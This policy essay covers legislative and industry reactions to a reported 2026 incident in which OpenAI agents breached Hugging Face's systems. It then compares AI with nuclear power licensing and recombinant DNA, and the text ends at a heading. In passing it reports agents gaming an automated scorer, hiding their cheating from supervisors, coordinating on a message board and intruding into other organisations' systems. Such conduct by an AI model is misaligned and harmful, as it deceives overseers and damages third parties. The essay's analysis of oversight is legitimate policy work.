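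The letter was easy to sign, so it is weak evidence of what companies would do when a slowdown became expensive. OpenAI had helped to write it, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some signatories went much further than the text. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the expected surge in AI capability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive.

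Some state legislators thought the companies should not wait for the federal government to act. In a letter of 4 September that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the companies to set up a joint pacing framework immediately and to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems.

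### Company heads call for a slower pace

By mid-September the heads of two leading developers publicly supported a slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described Amodei's plan as the most detailed. Under it, frontier developers would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. The US and other democratic governments would help the companies coordinate, then try to bring in authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

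Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting the evaluators. This part of the plan bears most directly on the July breach, because outsiders with badges can see internal use, which a release rule does not cover. Seeing it may not be enough, since OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' message board and let the run continue. An evaluator would also need the authority to stop a run, or at least a quick way to reach someone who had it.

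OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international rules for deciding when development "should slow or stop". Altman was more cautious, writing that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work has real costs. This is far less than a pause, since a company that spends a fifth more on computing to monitor its agents has slowed down in Altman's sense.

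Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is more optimistic about AI's future and opposed a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. Some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not keep their products safe on their own. That position is harder to defend because Meta's model had broken into another organisation's systems during a test that summer. On 23 September, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act.

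President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly the day before that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also quoted him as saying of the competition with China that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Yet his administration had already intervened against particular models, more forcefully than any of the bills' sponsors could. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model.

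### The American bill: a pause now and a permanent ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The breach was central to the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which reproduced messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, such as "We should obey collective".

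The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI, and introduce a permit scheme after the pause. The ban depends on a definition of superintelligence that the sponsors seem to have changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement, covered any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. Under the summary's wording, the ban could have covered a product already on sale.

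The version introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That is a higher bar, but still lower than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system could meet it by beating people only slightly. The bill would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Regulators would have to judge that ability from tests, because waiting for a demonstration would defeat the purpose of the ban.

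It is also unclear how far the ban extends below superintelligence. Casar told reporters that it covers systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' summary, described self-modification only as a warning sign for regulators. The difference matters because a strict ban on models that can deceive would probably prohibit some that already exist. OpenAI's agents, for example, tried to hide their cheating from the people supervising them.

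The pause would begin at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, a threshold based on their scale, not their behavior. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Unlike the 2025 statement, this defines what would end the pause, but it sets no date. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it quickly with undemanding rules.

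After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development began and obtain final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would presumably include internal tests like the one that led to the breach. The most restrictive American bill therefore contains a form of graduated authorisation. Its sponsors also want a ban on superintelligence, so permits alone would not satisfy them.

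Some people inside the industry supported the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill had no number on the day of its launch. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

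### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the UK parliament on 8 September. ControlAI wrote the bill and published a draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in detail from the version before parliament. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence.

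Building such a system would be a crime, whether the developer intended it or recklessly ignored the risk. The draft also restricts earlier steps, so that developers can be caught before they succeed. Ministers would have to list four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their models at any of these, such as filtering the training data and not rewarding such behaviour during training. Suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers.

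Another clause, which could affect AI companies sooner, would make it a crime to pursue automated AI research, meaning research in which AI systems act with "material autonomy". Companies already do something close to this. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, Axios reported. A company could stay within the law if a person approved the objectives and methods before each important stage, but it would lose much of the speed that makes automation worthwhile. If a company illegally built superintelligence, the court would have to order the destruction of the model and the hardware and software behind it, except anything needed as evidence.

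The bill is a private member's bill, which an individual MP introduces without the government's support. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 members of the two houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It has not ruled out legislation altogether, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

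The table lists the penalties the main proposals would impose for violations, according to the text of the U.S. House bill, the summary by Sanders and Casar, and ControlAI's draft.

| Proposal | Kind of demand | Whom it would bind | Maximum penalty | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to stop one model | AI companies above the revenue and cost thresholds | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders | Introduced 23 July |
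| Pacing the Frontier | Means to slow down later | Nobody; a request to the US government | None | Published 28 July; more than 1,200 signatures |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause now on advanced AI; permanent ban on superintelligence | Any person or company | 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Introduced 23 September |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Permanent ban, with limits on the steps towards it | Any person or company, and the British state | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is more | Presented 8 September; government opposed |

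Both bans are stricter than the October 2025 statement in one respect. The statement's signatories would have lifted the prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied. The 2026 bills contain no such condition, so if researchers learned to control superintelligence, legislators would have to repeal the law.

### How much of this came from the breach

The breach clearly affected the timing. Sanders built the case for the American ban around it, Lieu used it to press for a vote, and Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Whether it created the demands is less clear. ControlAI's parliamentary support, the data-centre bill, the draft of the Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's 4 June call for a globally coordinated way to pause all came before it. There had also been other alarms in 2026, beginning in April, when Anthropic revealed how good its unreleased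 Mythos model was at finding security flaws.

The sharpest change was that, according to Axios, some co-founders and chief scientists of AI companies had taken up a cause previously associated with sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. They were better placed than most people to understand what the agents had done, but they also stood to gain from a rule that bound their rivals. They supported pacing, while most of the pressure for a ban still came from campaigners and legislators.

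Much of the public's hostility has other causes. In September, Cappelletti reported on a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute. It found that 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the rise, and many people also worried about how data centres would affect their own area.

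An escaped agent does not affect rivers or power grids, so the breach should not be credited with those 12 points. Some of the rise could reflect a general dislike of AI that affects people's answers to any question about it, and the breach might have added to that dislike. But the local complaints are real enough to have brought Sanders and Bannon together against data centres. They also limit what graduated authorisation can achieve, because even perfect testing of every model before release would not help a family whose electricity bill had gone up.

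Politicians with national ambitions mostly chose regulation over a ban. In the days before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Cappelletti named both among the potential 2028 presidential candidates who were hurrying to show that they took AI seriously. Their choices suggest that politicians facing a demand for action have considerable freedom to choose their response, at least while the harm is still small.

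### The case for a ban

*Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) argues that if the people building a technology say they are losing control of it, society should not let them make it more powerful. The senator quoted Amodei on AI systems being "unpredictable and difficult to control" and cited Musk's opinion that humans would probably not be in control in ten years. The bill's announcement added that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell short, and that none had taken meaningful steps to do so.

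That last charge goes too far, since OpenAI halted some of its training after the breach. But OpenAI did this voluntarily and could choose to reverse it, which is a reason to want a law even if the company behaved better than Sanders said.

Supporters of a ban also argue that superintelligence differs in kind from other dangerous technologies. Sobel told parliament that it would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool, able to improve and copy itself and to resist attempts to shut it down. An article in PoliticsHome by the MP tabling the bill concluded that superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. Stepwise release relies on regulators being able to withdraw permission after something goes wrong, as when they recall a car. If supporters of a ban are right, it is the wrong remedy for superintelligence, which could defeat a regulator's attempt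 to recall it.

For the same reason, these campaigners do not want to wait for clearer evidence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Sanders quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the breach, who thought the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover and was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. Cotra had studied the agents' messages closely, so this opinion deserves attention, but it is a personal judgement about the future, not one of the investigation's findings.

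### Replies, and answers to them

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, one of the people Sanders quoted in support of a pause, opposes it. Patel had described how the agents organised themselves and sacrificed individual members for shared goals. When Sanders repeated this, Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026), and replied that pausing immediately would make an AI takeover more likely.

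Many researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Patel would support a pause just before that point to check that the systems about to begin it were well monitored, shared their developers' aims and could pass those aims on. An earlier pause might use up political will without producing that knowledge. Patel also warned that a global halt would be hard to sustain, and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating in the meantime. When the halt ended, developers could presumably use the extra computers to advance faster than before.

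Sanders and Casar's pause does have a purpose, since it would last until a regulator existed and had written its rules. That would give the government time to prepare but would not necessarily make the models any safer, because a department could fill every post without anyone learning how to control a more capable model. Sanders and Casar would answer Patel better if their pause ended only when developers had passed specified tests of monitoring and control. Sanders's earlier bill to stop building data centres would deal with the spare computers, though only in the United States.

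Patel's objection applies less well to a permanent ban, which is not meant to buy time. The main difficulty with such a ban is competition between countries. The argument is that if the United States stops and China does not, China will have the most powerful AI, and Americans will have given up their lead without making anyone safer. Axios noted that Chinese models that anyone can download were already closing the gap. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

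Sanders replied that such an agreement was possible, because Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their differences. The bill would make a worldwide ban an aim of American foreign policy and use export controls to help achieve it. But the Reagan precedent supports limits more than a ban, because the two leaders agreed to limit weapons that both countries already had. Inspectors can also count missiles more easily than they can find a training run on ordinary-looking computers. Nor does the precedent settle whether a pause should come before or after an international agreement. The pause would start in the United States as soon as the bill became law, whether or not China had agreed to anything.

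People's views of the race with China depend largely on whether they think anyone can control superintelligence. Trump's remark that the winner of superintelligence wins assumes that the winner would control it. Sobel's argument assumes that nobody could, so coming first would be no advantage and each country would have a selfish reason to stop. Nobody has settled this question, and a government that is unsure may keep racing as a precaution. Both governments would be more likely to stop if each believed that superintelligence can't be controlled and that the other government believed this too.

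A pause of uncertain length could also hurt the many people who own shares. Axios reported that about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Casar stressed that the bill would leave most AI alone and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. The bill would spare existing, smaller systems, but it would pause the next generation of models, which investors have paid for. A politician who supported the pause would have to explain any losses.

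Others think the danger is exaggerated. Some critics regard talk of an AI apocalypse as a form of advertising because it makes AI products seem powerful, and they would prefer governments to deal with harms that people already suffer. After the breach, some people even claimed that Hugging Face had gained from a publicity stunt, though DW called such claims unsubstantiated. The records of the attack make that hard to believe, and OpenAI had little to gain from breaking into another company, failing to notice for a week and then having to admit it.

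The breach is weaker evidence against a more careful version of this objection. The agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer, and the breach did not show that they had a goal of taking over anything. Someone could accept everything in the record and still think that better monitoring is enough, though the same record could lead others to ask what a far more capable system would do to get a good score.

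## Nuclear power after its accidents

Regulators licensed nuclear reactors in steps decades before anyone proposed the same for AI. Three serious accidents have since tested how well licensing protects a technology from a ban.

In the United States, an electricity company needed a construction permit and an operating licence for each reactor. To get the permit, it submitted a preliminary design and an analysis of the site. The regulator's staff and a committee of outside experts reviewed these, and a licensing board held a public hearing. Several years later, when the plant was nearly finished, the company applied for the operating licence by submitting the final design and its plans for running the reactor. The regulator, since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could inspect the plant at any time and suspend or revoke the licence.

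The two regulatory steps for each plant were weaker in practice than on paper. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) reports that many companies started building with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete. The regulator therefore had to judge much of the design after the company had spent so much that a refusal would have been very costly. The industry also rushed to build new plants before it had enough experience with the previous generation. Although each plant went through both steps, nobody required evidence that the technology as a whole worked at one size before the industry moved to the next.

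### The three accidents

On 28 March 1979, the cooling water pumps failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened as designed to relieve the pressure, but then stuck open. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the thick building around the reactor kept most of the radioactive material inside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had licensed the reactor thirteen months earlier.

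The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made the same mistake, without serious consequences. The warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Regulators had examined the plant thoroughly before it opened but had no dependable way to pass on later lessons from other plants.

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. Its design had a dangerous flaw that the authorities had not explained to the operators, and it lacked a strong containment building. The fire burned for about ten days and spread fallout across Europe. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators that powered the cooling system at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

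| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Mostly inert gases; the average dose nearby was about a sixth of a chest X-ray | The largest of any reactor accident | Roughly a tenth of Chernobyl's iodine-131 and a fifth of its caesium-137 |
| **Deaths from the explosion or radiation** | None detected | About 30 within months; estimates of eventual cancer deaths run from 4,000 among the most exposed people to 16,000 or more across Europe | One worker's cancer death accepted for compensation; a projected 130 in total |
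| **People who left home** | About 140,000, mostly for a few days | More than 300,000, mostly for good | About 160,000 |

The long-term estimates for Chernobyl differ so much because they depend on how researchers treat very small doses. Multiplying a tiny risk by hundreds of millions of people gives thousands of deaths that no doctor could identify. For Fukushima, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, summarizes a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation. Many of those who died were old or ill. The evacuation, which was meant to protect people from radiation, seems to have killed far more of them than the radiation will.

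Three Mile Island did the least physical harm but still caused enormous alarm, partly because officials contradicted one another. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) titles its chapter on Thursday of that week "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and its chapter on Friday "Going to Hell in a Handbasket".

### Reform and decline in the United States

Congress did not ban nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident, but the NRC granted no full-power operating licence for seventeen months, in effect a short moratorium. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes reforms that included stricter inspections, new training standards for operators and changes to the licensing procedure. Over the rest of the decade the NRC licensed more than forty more reactors, and in 1988 nuclear plants supplied 20 per cent of American electricity for the first time,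 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics, Supporters of Nuclear Power*. Three Mile Island's Unit 1, which the accident had not damaged, restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, as Physics Today reported.

The NRC paused licensing, suspended the plant next door, corrected the rules and then resumed licensing, which is close to what supporters of graduated authorisation would want. But the industry stopped growing. The NRC did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012, and many people blame the accident, arguing that the rules that followed made reactors too expensive to build.

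The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island doesn't explain the decline of American reactor construction well, because the decline began years earlier. Orders for new reactors peaked at 41 in 1973 and had fallen to two by 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. The average time needed to build a plant had grown from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. Koomey and Hultman found that about 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before 1979. Companies later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

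The main reason was probably weaker demand. Electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities had ordered plants expecting this to continue. Growth then fell to about 3 per cent. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. Interest rates near 20 per cent around 1980 also made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for a decade. France, Germany and Britain suffered delays and rising costs too, though they had no accident like Three Mile Island.

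Koomey and Hultman accept that the Three Mile Island accident did some damage. New rules raised the cost of plants already under construction, and the industry lost credibility because it had assured the public that such an accident could not happen. Their evidence is strongest on when the decline began, but it cannot show how many orders would have returned in the 1990s without the accident.

The reforms also gave opponents a new way to stop individual plants. After the accident, the NRC required a workable plan for evacuating the surrounding area. The local county on Long Island, near New York, refused to take part in any such plan for the Shoreham reactor. The company finished the plant for more than $5 billion and eventually obtained a full licence, but gave it up without ever selling power commercially. No legislature had banned the plant, but when a technology needs many approvals,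 its opponents have many chances to block it.

### Four countries, four responses

In Italy, Chernobyl led to a referendum in November 1987. Its three nuclear questions concerned narrow matters, such as the government's power to override local councils when choosing sites, and none proposed a ban on nuclear power. About 80 per cent voted to abolish the government's override, and politicians interpreted this as a rejection of the technology. The government adopted a five-year moratorium, and Italy's last reactors had closed permanently by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but voters rejected the plan in a second referendum in June 2011, three months after Fukushima.

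Germany had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s, and Chernobyl's fallout reached much of the country. In 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed to close every reactor over about two decades. In 2010, only months before Fukushima, Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the deadline into the 2030s. Around 250,000 people protested across the country after Fukushima, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). Within days of the accident, Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline for checks, and they never restarted. By the end of June 2011, parliament had voted to close all reactors by 2022. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

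Japan is the clearest example of a government stopping a whole technology by withholding approval, without passing a ban. Its reactors had to stop for routine maintenance about once a year, and after the Fukushima accident they could not start again without meeting new safety rules and, in practice, getting the consent of local politicians. By May 2012 all of them were off. Two later ran for about a year, but otherwise Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

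France, which got around three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, kept using nuclear power after all three accidents. After Fukushima, the regulator ordered extra emergency equipment at every plant. A 2015 law set a target of cutting nuclear power's share to half, but the government postponed the deadline and parliament dropped the target in 2023.

### Why the responses differed

Better licensing does not explain why France kept nuclear power and Germany gave it up. France had no legally independent nuclear regulator until 2006, twenty years after Chernobyl. Germany had strict licensing and had never had a major reactor accident. In May 2011 its expert commission on reactor safety found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, but parliament still voted by a very large majority to close them. This is the most discouraging case for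 anyone who expects a careful permit scheme to protect a technology from a ban, because the German scheme had worked and the accident happened 9,000 kilometres away under another country's scheme.

The existing political situation in each country explains more. Germany had an anti-nuclear party that had already been in government, a mass movement and a finished plan from 2000 that Merkel could revive, so all of Kingdon's streams were in place. An election was also due within weeks in Baden-Württemberg, a large state that Merkel's party had governed for decades, and the party lost it to a coalition led by the Greens. In France, the main parties of left and right had both supported nuclear power since the oil crisis, and the state owned most of the company that ran the plants, so opponents of nuclear power had few places to apply pressure.

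Dependence on nuclear power also matters, though less than one might expect. Italy got under 5 per cent of its electricity from reactors in 1986 and could give them up at little cost. But Germany got about a quarter, not far from Japan's share, and closed its plants permanently. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that the German companies that owned the plants had reasons not to resist too strongly. A tax on nuclear fuel would have taken much of the profit from running the reactors longer, and the same companies owned coal plants that earned more once the reactors had closed.

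Austria shows that a country can ban nuclear power without an accident. In November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters rejected starting up a completed reactor, and parliament then prohibited nuclear power. In 1976, California had stopped approving new plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of the waste. The government still has no way to do so, and the moratorium remains in force. The accidents gave existing anti-nuclear movements an opportunity, as the breach at Hugging Face later did for opponents of superintelligence.

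### What the closures cost

Germany was building wind and solar power while it closed reactors, so estimating the cost of its decision to close them requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Jarvis and colleagues used hourly data on German power plants from 2010 to 2017 to train a machine-learning model that predicted each plant's output from conditions including demand, weather and fuel prices. They then ran the model once with the reactors closed and once with them still running, and compared the results.

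The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, imports about a fifth and gas about a sixth. German coal plants' output stayed roughly level over the period, but according to the model it would have fallen without the closures. The closures raised carbon dioxide emissions from power plants by 13 per cent, and the added air pollution caused more than 1,100 extra deaths a year.

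Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12 billion a year in their 2020 working paper, then lowered it to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the published journal version. Most of the cost still comes from air pollution deaths, so the earlier death estimate may also be too high. They concluded that the closures would seem worthwhile only to someone who greatly exaggerated how likely or how costly a nuclear accident was. That conclusion seems to hold for the years studied, even at the bottom of the range, but it would be weaker for later years if the phase-out led Germany to build more wind and solar power than it otherwise would have.

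Campaigners give larger figures. WePlanet (2026), a group that supports nuclear power, attributed 24,000 premature deaths to the phase-out, but assumed that fossil fuels had replaced almost all the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues' finding on imports suggests that this assumption is too simple.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that electricity prices in Japan rose when imported fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, and that people used less electricity as a result and more of them died in very cold weather. If the same effect held across the country, these deaths would exceed the researchers' estimate of the accident's own toll, including evacuation deaths and projected cancers, within about four years. That implies at least 340 deaths a year. This extrapolation is uncertain because the effect of cold depends on housing and heating, which vary across Japan.

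Hardly anyone in either country could name someone who had died because a reactor was shut down. The deaths were scattered and had familiar causes, unlike the deaths Slovic found people dread. In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, 81 per cent of German residents still supported the phase-out. A government that bans a technology after a frightening accident may therefore face little pressure to reconsider, even if the ban causes more deaths than the accident did.

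### An industry that inspects itself

In December 1979, in response to the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Another accident at the worst-run plant could end the whole industry, so each company had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees later titled his book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, after a phrase for this situation.

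INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other companies. They watch people at work, compare the plant with the best in the industry and give it a grade. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives of other companies learn how a poor performer is doing. Ellis, a former head of INPO, said the system works partly because of this pressure from the industry, the involvement of chief executives and INPO's exclusive focus on safety.

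Operators that do badly in inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. American operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own together, so each helps to pay for damage at the others' plants. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that a company must belong to INPO to buy this insurance, and that INPO's inspections affect the price. Since 1975, a law had required operators to contribute to compensation after a major accident anywhere in the country, but shared costs alone did not lead them to create an inspection body. They did so only after an accident happened.

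INPO also relies on the government. It cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. Trout describes how INPO once forced out the leaders of a badly run company by passing damaging information to the NRC. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil. The commission's co-chairman wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

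Reasonable evidence suggests that American reactors became safer. A 1981 study, which Trout cites, inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The government had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a later review of incidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 years combined. At the insurers' rate, about ten cores should have suffered serious damage in that time, but none has melted.

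It is much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC tightened its rules at the same time and operators gained decades of experience. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections, so this praise is partly self-interested.

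The arrangement may not survive the arrival of new companies. INPO membership is voluntary, and many new reactor companies come from Silicon Valley and have never run a plant. Of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026, though several others said they might join later. Established operators may see INPO as protection from other operators' mistakes, but start-ups that have no plants to lose are more likely to see it as an expense.

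Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that AI developers are hostages of each other too, because a disaster at one would damage them all. He thinks they should form a similar body before an accident, probably around compulsory insurance. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also argues that such bodies can play a useful role. For example, an INPO for AI could have required Google to tell other developers promptly about its models' intrusions in the summer of 2026.

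Copying INPO would be difficult, though, because AI developers compete for the same customers. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so a manager from Ohio could inspect a plant in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would help his company take customers from the plant's owner. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete. Independent evaluators could avoid this problem, but they would not bring the peer pressure that INPO's members think is important.

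### Governments change their minds

Several countries have recently reconsidered their bans. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. Italy's government approved a draft law that year to allow nuclear power again, and Switzerland's government proposed lifting its ban on new plants. In January 2026 the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at another plant in Japan, the company's first restart since the accident. In the United States, the owner of Three Mile Island's Unit 1 plans to reopen it to sell electricity to Microsoft, partly for data centres. Requests to restart closed plants now have their own section in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

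Most of these governments were responding to expensive gas, climate targets and rising demand for electricity. A better safety record helped but had not been enough by itself. The change also came late. Italy has had no working reactor for more than 35 years, and Germany, which has kept its ban, is dismantling its plants. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, most voters in a referendum supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

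### How far the comparison with AI goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including weapons. The most common objection to the analogy is that the technologies are too different. A reactor does one thing, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital, hard to detect and changing quickly. Germany had seventeen reactors in 2011 and could easily check that each had stopped, but no government could check that every copy of an AI model had stopped running. In a working paper on AI regulation, Koonin counts verification among the hard limits on any rules for AI development.

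This objection is a strong argument against copying nuclear rules. Software has no close equivalent to a licence for a particular building with a fence and resident inspectors. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can be useful, because it may also show which policies would fail. Nuclear plants are far easier to control than software, yet regulators still could not prevent a foreign accident from ending the industry they oversaw.

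The differences matter less for public pressure. After Fukushima, Germans decided that they no longer wanted reactors without waiting to learn whether their own had the same fault in the layout of their generators. People who see one company's AI agents out of control may likewise reject every company's. The pace of AI development could make this worse. The public had years between one nuclear plant and the next to see whether reforms had worked, but AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator may still be investigating one accident when a more capable model arrives.

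## Recombinant DNA: a research pause replaced by graded containment

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA, the molecule that carries genes, from different organisms. They usually insert it into a bacterium, which copies the added gene as it multiplies and may also make the protein the gene encodes, such as human insulin.

Supporters of graduated authorisation cite recombinant DNA more often than any other technology. In 1974 some of the scientists who had developed it called for a halt to certain experiments, and two years later the US government issued rules that required more precautions for riskier work. Some politicians still tried to stop or restrict the research, but the United States never banned it.

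### The pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning an experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One step would have put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, called Berg to object, and Berg postponed that step after consulting other scientists.

By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made it much easier to cut and rejoin DNA. When researchers heard about this at a conference that June, one called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

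The result was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), usually called the Berg letter. Its eleven signatories asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new abilities to resist antibiotics or make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories feared that altered *E. coli* might spread among people and pass the new genes to other bacteria. They acknowledged this was a "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

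Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause was unusually easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work and the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who led the field. It also had a purpose and a likely end, because the letter called for an international meeting early the next year to decide how to proceed.

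### Four days at Asilomar

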